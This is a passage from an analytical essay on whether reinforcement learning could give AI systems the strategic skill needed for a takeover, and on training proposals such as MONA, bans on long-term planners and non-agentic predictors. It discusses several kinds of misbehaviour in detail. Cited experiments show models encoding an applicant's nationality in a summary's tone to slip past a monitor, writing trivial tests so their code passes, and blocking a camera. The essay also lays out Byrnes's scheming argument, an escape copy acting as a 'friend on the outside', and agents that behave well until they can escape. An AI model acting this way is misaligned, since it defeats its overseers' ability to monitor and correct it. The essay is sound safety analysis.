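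A developer could separate these explanations by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. One such comparison would need four versions of the same model:

- (i) the base model, with just enough fine-tuning to use the test's tools
- (ii) that model after RL on mathematics and ordinary programming only
- (iii) that model after RL on the developer's full range of tasks
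- (iv) that model after more imitation of text, with as much computation as (ii) received

The tester would then give all four the same tasks in simulated business, negotiation and network security, after checking that (ii) had not trained on these tasks or close relatives. If (ii) did clearly better than both (i) and (iv), skill from mathematics and programming must have carried over. If only (iii) improved, RL had taught skills that worked only on tasks similar to the practice tasks. If (i) already did about as well as the others, the skill came from text.

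The tester should give the base model many attempts at each task and record how far each version gets as well as whether it finishes. Otherwise, a base model that can do most of the steps but rarely completes them all, as in the twenty-step example, would appear unable to do any of them.

AISI compared two versions of Mythos Preview in its May results. An outside tester would have to know what training came between them to find the cause of the improvement, and usually only the developer knows that.

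### Rehearsing the parts

Reed's objection to simulated elections is stronger for a takeover. Nobody can build a simulator of a whole society that is accurate enough to train in, and a real attempt can't be repeated. A system would therefore have to succeed on its first attempt.

The usual reply is that a system can practise the component skills separately. Military officers train this way for wars that haven't happened, practising navigation, supply and command separately. The cyber tests give some support to the idea that improving the component skills improves performance on the whole task. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks, each of which tests a specific skill in isolation. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them and was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones.

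But those 32 steps belong to one field, where a model learns quickly whether a step worked. In a takeover, the parts would interfere with one another. An intrusion that someone notices could frighten off an ally who took months to win over. A system that had practised intrusion and persuasion only separately would not have learned about that trade-off. Vending-Bench does combine several skills under a single score, so developers can have models practise some combinations on a small scale.

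Systems could also learn from real work. Cotra thinks powerful models are more likely to build on years of experience from earlier systems that companies deployed than to get most of their ability in a laboratory, as Alex does in her simplified story. Reed expects something similar. An AI system that manages real negotiations gets feedback from real people, without a simulator. However, it gains experience only as fast as those negotiations proceed, so the skill could still come late.

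### Environments that people build

Even where a simulator exists, people had to build it. Sutton's supporters can argue that human limits therefore still apply, because a model trained by RL learns only what the designers thought to include. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, where he calls the training environments "human furnished playgrounds". He is giving the strongest version of Sutton's case, which he doesn't fully agree with.

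Patel answers that learning from people and learning from results work together. He describes imitation as RL with one-token episodes, in which the model is rewarded for how well it predicts the next token. The knowledge it gains gives it a starting point from which it can learn whether a proof or a program works. Models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after such training, which they couldn't have done starting from random weights.

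This shows that a human starting point needn't hold a system back, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about environments. A better answer is that designers can set a problem without knowing its solution. People invented the rules of Go, and AlphaGo Zero still found moves that no one had taught it. AISI's researchers built Zero Energy, and the models found routes through it that the researchers hadn't planted.

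Designers do control which consequences exist in the training environment. If nobody programs the simulated customers to complain to newspapers, a model can't learn to account for bad press. In network security, designers can copy real software, which reproduces most of the consequences. In politics, they would have to invent the reactions of voters, officials and soldiers, or have another language model play them, and the trainee would learn to handle that model's portrayal of people.

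Human labour may also limit the supply of environments. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post. AISI built it as a test, whereas developers can generate many variations of training environments automatically. Still, if difficult environments take months to build and models exhaust them within hours, models could run short of practice at the edge of their competence. AI systems that help to build environments would ease the shortage, at least in subjects where a program can check the results.

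### Work that is hard to check

RL improves whatever the score measures. When people can't easily tell good work from bad, a model scores higher by making its work look good, and its actual quality may hardly improve. Ngo and colleagues cite language models that learned to write text that the reward system scored very highly but human raters thought was bad. Plans for gaining power are extremely hard to check, so one might expect a model to be poor at making them even after it becomes excellent at programming.

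An online discussion of this objection in 2026 began with the worry that AI systems would do careless safety research and make it look convincing. A sceptic asked why the same carelessness wouldn't ruin any complicated takeover plan, and compared such systems to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, who kept up an elaborate deception for years but never had a working product.

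The sceptic's opponent replied that this depends on why the work is sloppy. If a system can't do better, its takeover plan will be sloppy too. But if it could do good safety research and is only trying to look successful, it might work much harder on a plan it wanted to succeed. The opponent thought present systems are somewhere between the two. The takeover they had in mind involved far more capable systems that could run the research and manufacturing for a robot army without human help. People can check whether a robot army works, even if they can't check whether safety research is sound.

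The sceptic was not persuaded, because equipping an army involves many judgements that are hard to check, such as whether a supplier is honest. Outside AI systems might also be trying to cheat the buyer. If every system in the chain mainly optimises for appearing to succeed, any of those judgements could be wrong without anyone noticing.

The opponent is right that motive matters, because a system that does poor work on purpose has more skill than it shows. But wanting a plan to succeed doesn't teach a system how to make it succeed. If training never rewarded good political judgement over judgement that only seems good, the system may not be able to tell them apart in its own plans, however hard it tries. The opponent avoids this difficulty by assuming systems that are better than people at nearly everything relevant. That is a legitimate way to describe a danger, but like Cotra's scenario,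 it assumes that the skill has carried over.

The more a takeover depends on steps whose results are hard to check, the more this objection counts against premise (3). It is clear almost at once whether an intrusion worked, and within weeks whether a factory produces what it should. But it may not be clear whether a minister will keep a promise under pressure until the promise is tested, and RL helps least in such cases. A system with such uneven skills would probably do better with a plan that depended on computers and money than with one that depended on loyalty. This is some reason to doubt that human coups are the right model for what an AI system would attempt.

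### Skill against opposition

Premise (4) requires the skill to work against people who are trying to prevent it, but most of the strongest results come from tests without such people. AISI notes that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and Zero Energy had no human defence team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the Zero Energy results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

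An active defender can change the odds a great deal. Suppose each of 32 steps has a 2% chance of alerting someone, independently of the others. The chance of finishing unnoticed is

$$0.98^{32} \approx 0.52$$

If each step has a 10% chance of raising an alert, the chance of finishing undetected falls to about 3%. A model could therefore complete every run on an undefended network and still be caught almost every time on a defended one. But real defenders are often slow, and many organisations have none on duty at night, so a fast attacker might finish before anyone responds.

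Human debaters tried hard to be more persuasive than an AI, but lost. Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of them back to study the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have said at points in their own conversations. After about eight hours of study, their persuasive effect had risen by only one point, which could be chance. Studying a stronger system has helped board game players, but it evidently doesn't always let people catch up.

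However, the effect of the conversations mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect from the same conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A persuader who wanted lasting influence would have to keep talking to people, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms can restrict who gets to do that. In a real contest, opponents would also argue the other side, which nobody did in these conversations.

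Human institutions could also use AI systems of their own. This would help most with skills such as finding weaknesses in software, where defenders can check a system's work and fix the fault before an attacker finds it. It would help less with judging whether a plot is under way. If the defenders used a copy of the model they suspected, they would need an independent reason to trust its answers.

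## What the argument implies for warning signs and training choices

How well people could resist a power-seeking AI system also depends on how much warning they get. The amount of warning depends partly on where the system's strategic skill comes from, because the source affects which dangerous abilities appear first.

### Two orders of events

Suppose strategic skill comes mostly from text. Pretraining text contains many millions of lies but, according to the argument from scarce examples, few detailed plots, so systems would learn to lie fluently before they could plot a takeover well. During that period, any systems that also sought power might make clumsy attempts to get it. For example, an agent might copy itself to a rented server and pay with an account that its developer checks every week. People would see the attempt fail and could prepare for a better one.

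Getting early warning from failed plots depends on systems being as bad at judging plots as they are at carrying them out. A system that knew it would fail could behave well and wait, which takes little skill. A pure imitator could plausibly have such poor judgment, since it may write persuasively about a plan without being able to tell whether it would work.

If strategic skill comes from RL, when it appears depends on which tasks developers choose and how much computation they use. Lying and plotting may then arrive close together. Dearnaley thought deceit would become a serious danger once a system could stick to a plan over an extended period, and a developer that wants an agent to run month-long projects trains that ability. Suppose agents start making visible attempts at plotting when they can carry out day-long plans and become dangerous when they can carry out month-long ones. A month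 has about 20 working days, so the gap is a little over four doublings in plan length. If plotting followed METR's software trend, which nobody has shown, closing that gap would take about a year and a half at four months per doubling.

Even so, RL probably wouldn't teach every part of the skill at once, because a system gets feedback on computer intrusion sooner than on winning people's loyalty. An RL-trained system's early attempts might therefore combine expert hacking with inept handling of people, and someone waiting for a botched coup could overlook them.

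### Whether anyone would treat failures as warnings

Developers can also reasonably expect some warning from RL, because a model that learns by trial and error has to fail at many of its attempts, and they can record each one. If training rewards fooling a grader, early versions of the model will probably do it badly enough for people to notice.

Developers have sometimes acted on failures like these. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, which failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures before restoring limited access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on the latest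 models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer.

The second case was only partly a response to failure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and early evidence of an upcoming model's hacking ability. Still, the company accepted delays to its research, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) it says that its new requirements slow its releases. So a developer can treat a failure as a warning when the failure is obvious and embarrassing.

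Developers naturally respond to bad behaviour by training it away, but afterwards nobody can easily tell whether the model has stopped misbehaving or has become harder to catch. Suppose a model misbehaves 20 times a month and its overseers notice ten of those cases. After further training, they notice only one a month. The model may now misbehave twice a month, with overseers still noticing half the cases, or it may still misbehave 20 times, with overseers noticing only 5%. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones.

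### Whether training on behaviour teaches concealment

The argument so far has assumed that some systems want power, but training on long tasks could make a system a good strategist without making it want power. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that one very common kind of training would also make it want power. This training uses "behaviorist" rewards, which depend only on what an outside observer could see, namely the system's actions and the state of the world. Nearly all the rewards described so far are of this kind, including passed tests and won games. By scheming, Byrnes means pretending to be cooperative while looking for a chance to do something drastic, such as taking over the world.

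His argument starts from the fact that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose a model gains 1 point from a lie that nobody notices and loses 1 point when someone catches it, and overseers catch 90% of lies. If the model can't predict which lies they will catch, the average lie scores

$$0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 1 = -0.8$$

and RL trains it to be honest. But suppose the overseers check every figure in a report and never check the explanations. A lie in an explanation then scores +1 every time. The model can learn to be scrupulous about figures and careless about explanations, although the overseers still catch 90% of lies overall.

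Some people hope that a model would learn the simpler rule, "don't lie". Byrnes replies that RL systems already learn rules with exceptions. In Pac-Man, touching a ghost is bad except when the ghosts turn blue, and a game-playing system can learn that easily.

Byrnes also doubts that honeypots, or fake opportunities to misbehave, would remove the desire to misbehave. A prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished several times learns which escapes fail, but he still wants to escape and will walk out if a riot leaves the front door open. Byrnes still recommends honeypots as a check on whether training has worked.

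The step from small dishonesty to takeover relies on the same reasoning as the power-seeking theorems. An uncontrolled copy of the system on the internet could gather money and computing power to help with whatever the original was trying to do, from winning video games to writing scientific papers. Byrnes calls the copy a "friend on the outside". He admits that this part of the argument isn't conclusive, because RL often fails to find strategies that would score well.

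Byrnes is mainly concerned with a future kind of AI that learns as the brain does. He extends the argument to language models only if their competence comes "overwhelmingly from RL rather than from pretraining", and he thinks that isn't true of current models. In his view, pretraining gives them a tendency towards good behaviour, which RL with checkable answers gradually wears away. He points out that models trained this way have often lied and cheated.

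The opposing view is that a model built on human text will keep roughly human dispositions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, wrote in a statement to US senators that imitating people should give language models human-like objectives, but that nobody can determine which ones or when they might become active. Human-like dispositions would be only mildly reassuring, because the people in the written record include swindlers and tyrants. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that even ordinary human self-preservation and moral flaws would be dangerous in a system that could think faster than people and run many copies of itself.

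RL's small share of the information in a model doesn't settle the matter either. If a model's goals are as compact as one of Byrnes's readers suggested, ten bits from RL could change its motives a great deal while adding little to its knowledge. It would be useful to measure how much a model's willingness to deceive changes during RL, especially when it has reason to think that nobody is checking.

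### Banning long-term planners

If dangerous skill came mostly from text, restricting RL would deprive developers of useful products and remove little of the danger. The case for changing how developers use RL is therefore strongest if the reply's four premises hold.

The strictest proposal, made by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, is to ban developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. The paper defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Lead author Michael Cohen gave RL agents with long horizons as the central example in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy.

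Cohen argues that a very advanced RL agent would be good at getting reward and, because people can withhold reward, would get more of it by removing their ability to interfere. Testing can't rule this out, because a test that gives the agent a real chance to escape is dangerous, and a capable enough agent may recognise a fake chance and behave well until it is free. He warns that a method of tricking agents could work for years, with hundreds of papers supporting it, and then fail on the first agent that recognises the trick.

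A regulator would need a way to decide which systems count as sufficiently capable. Cohen suggests a list of dangerous abilities, with estimates of the computation and training needed to reach them. He accepts that this would also stop some harmless systems, at least until researchers can draw the line more accurately. Cohen and colleagues also want developers to report relevant work to the government. They did not think 2024's systems were dangerous in this way, according to a press summary, *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems that cannot be safely tested* (2024).

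The amount of computation is a poor guide to strategic skill if that skill depends on practice. *DipLLM* beat Cicero at no-press Diplomacy with a small fraction as much training data, so a modest amount of training on well-chosen tasks can matter more than a large amount on others. Later proposals would regulate behaviour more directly. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would measure and limit a system's agency separately from its intelligence. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) would base regulation on how far an agent acts without human involvement.

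Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he thinks they would act no better than a person however well they predicted human text. But hardly any leading model would qualify. In 2024 he called chatbots an "unholy hybrid", meaning that they were technically reinforcement learners but were strong because of what they had learned from text. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning.

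### Whether RL makes a given level of skill safer

Late in 2024, after OpenAI announced its o3 model, two people argued online about whether developers should use RL to make models more capable at all. The opponent thought models trained only on text were fairly safe. They learn to produce text like what people write, so training gives them little reason to exceed human level or lie strategically. RL rewards a whole sequence of tokens for its outcome, which encourages planning. He did not object to light training that makes a model polite and helpful, or to scaffolding, meaning software that combines many calls to a model into a larger system.

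His opponent, a machine-learning researcher, agreed that RL makes any given model riskier. But he preferred to reach a given level of ability with a weaker text model plus more RL and scaffolding, because more of the reasoning would then be in readable text. He imagined training two models to do modular addition (finding the remainder when, say, 6 + 2 is divided by 5). A large model learns to give the answer immediately, and nobody knows how. A small model can't do this, but after RL it writes out the steps and does equally well. Since it needs the steps, they probably show how it reached the answer. A researcher can check by changing a step and seeing whether the answer gets worse.

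The opponent of RL replied that nobody should take the level of ability as given. On this view, the first priority was to stay below a dangerous level, so it would be an advantage if text-only systems turned out weaker. These systems could also write out their reasoning without this kind of RL. The researcher doubted that text-only systems would ever handle long chains of reasoning well, and expected companies to build bigger and more opaque text models instead. He hoped that success with RL would make those models less attractive.

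Much of this disagreement is about what companies would do, and each side is right if its own assumption about that holds. If a developer will reach a certain level of ability with or without RL, readable reasoning is valuable. If forgoing RL would keep systems weaker, RL should be compared with a less capable system, and it looks worse. For strategy in particular, the evidence that RL can go far beyond imitation favours the opponent of RL, because it suggests that imitation alone would not produce the same level of skill.

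An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues also provides evidence against relying on readable reasoning. A language model assessed invented loan applications by first rewriting each one without the applicant's nationality, then deciding from the rewritten text alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

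Through ordinary RL, the model learned to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, it described the finances favourably. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it described the same income and expenses as leaving very little to spare. The monitor almost never flagged this, and the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality.

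The researcher in the online debate suggested occasionally rewording a model's reasoning to destroy hidden messages. That might work here, but the message would survive any rewording that preserved the tone.

### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues tested in that experiment, keeps RL but removes the distant reward. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary RL counts later rewards too, so an early action gets credit for whatever it makes possible. For the action at step $t$, MONA instead maximizes

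$$r^I_t + r^A_t$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to.

In Generals.io, an agent trained this way could still learn to take castles, because an overseer who knows the game can see why a castle is worth having. But it would get no credit for a move that paid off 300 turns later for reasons the overseer hadn't understood. Similarly, an assistant might earn approval for introducing itself to a general, but it would get no further reward if the introduction later helped with a coup.

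In the loan experiment, the model trained with MONA performed about as well as it could without using nationality. Changing the applicant's nationality did not change its decisions.

In a second experiment, on programming, the model earned points for writing valid, correct tests for a problem, then more points for writing code that passed them. With ordinary RL, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. Its code passed these tests and did badly on the researchers' own. With MONA, it scored lower during training but wrote better code. Both versions received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also reinforced the writing of the tests.

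These experiments had only two steps, so the researchers also built a longer task in a small grid world. The agent earns 1 point for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the task when it detects a block going in. If the agent first pushes one block in front of the camera, it can put both blocks in the hole and earn 2 points. The second point outweighs the step penalty if this takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera, whereas one trained with MONA pushed in a single block.

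MONA has a serious drawback inherent in its method: the system can't go far beyond what its overseers understand, a limit that RL on outcomes removes. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's fifth-line shoulder hit would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because experts didn't see its value beforehand. The limit is still higher than for imitation, since people can recognise a good plan that they couldn't have thought of.

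The agent's performance also depends on the judgement of the people who approve its actions. In the grid world, when the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do well, and looking further ahead makes cheating more likely. This would be a problem in politics, where even experts are often wrong about which step will help.

The overseer also can't improve the approval by watching what happens next. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it. The model being trained soon learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the decisions.

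MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as hard-coding the expected answers. Overseers therefore have to divide the work into steps small enough for them to judge. The method doesn't guarantee good motives either, because a model might have acquired bad ones elsewhere.

Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for systems whose cheating people might miss. They don't recommend it for current systems, since people can still detect and correct most cheating before it does great harm. Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he doesn't think it could produce a sufficiently capable system. But he thinks that today's training is still somewhat like MONA, that this has limited the damage, and that developers may give it up to make systems more capable. One way to do so would be to reward results at the end of ever longer tasks.

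### Predictors that do not act

Bengio and colleagues would avoid training an agent at all. They propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts, one that generates theories that could explain the data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its training rewards accurate explanation and never depends on the effects of its answers in the world, so it gets no practice at achieving anything.

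A predictor can still influence events. If it forecasts that a candidate will lose, donors may stop giving, which may make the forecast come true. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the predictor didn't exist or had no effect. They would use the system to help scientists, to assist research on more advanced AI, and as a guardrail on agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high.

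The proposal by Bengio and colleagues is a research plan and lacks the experimental support that MONA has. It also leaves people to decide what to do with the answers, which is slower than letting an agent act. Someone could turn a good predictor into a planner by asking it about ten thousand plans and carrying out the one most likely to succeed, a crude version of the search that made AlphaGo Zero so strong. Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of the system to block harmful answers, but this works only if the people using the system leave that copy in place.

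Commercial pressure makes that a concern. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to undo any such restriction, and writes of a system that is not an agent, "We can and will make it an agent." The same pressure would work against a ban on long-term planners and MONA, because a company may get a more capable product by training on outcomes.

OpenAI has chosen to continue with RL. The Indian Express reported that in September 2026 the company proposed that frontier RL runs should combine alignment training, containment and monitoring, with safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) as a long-term aim.
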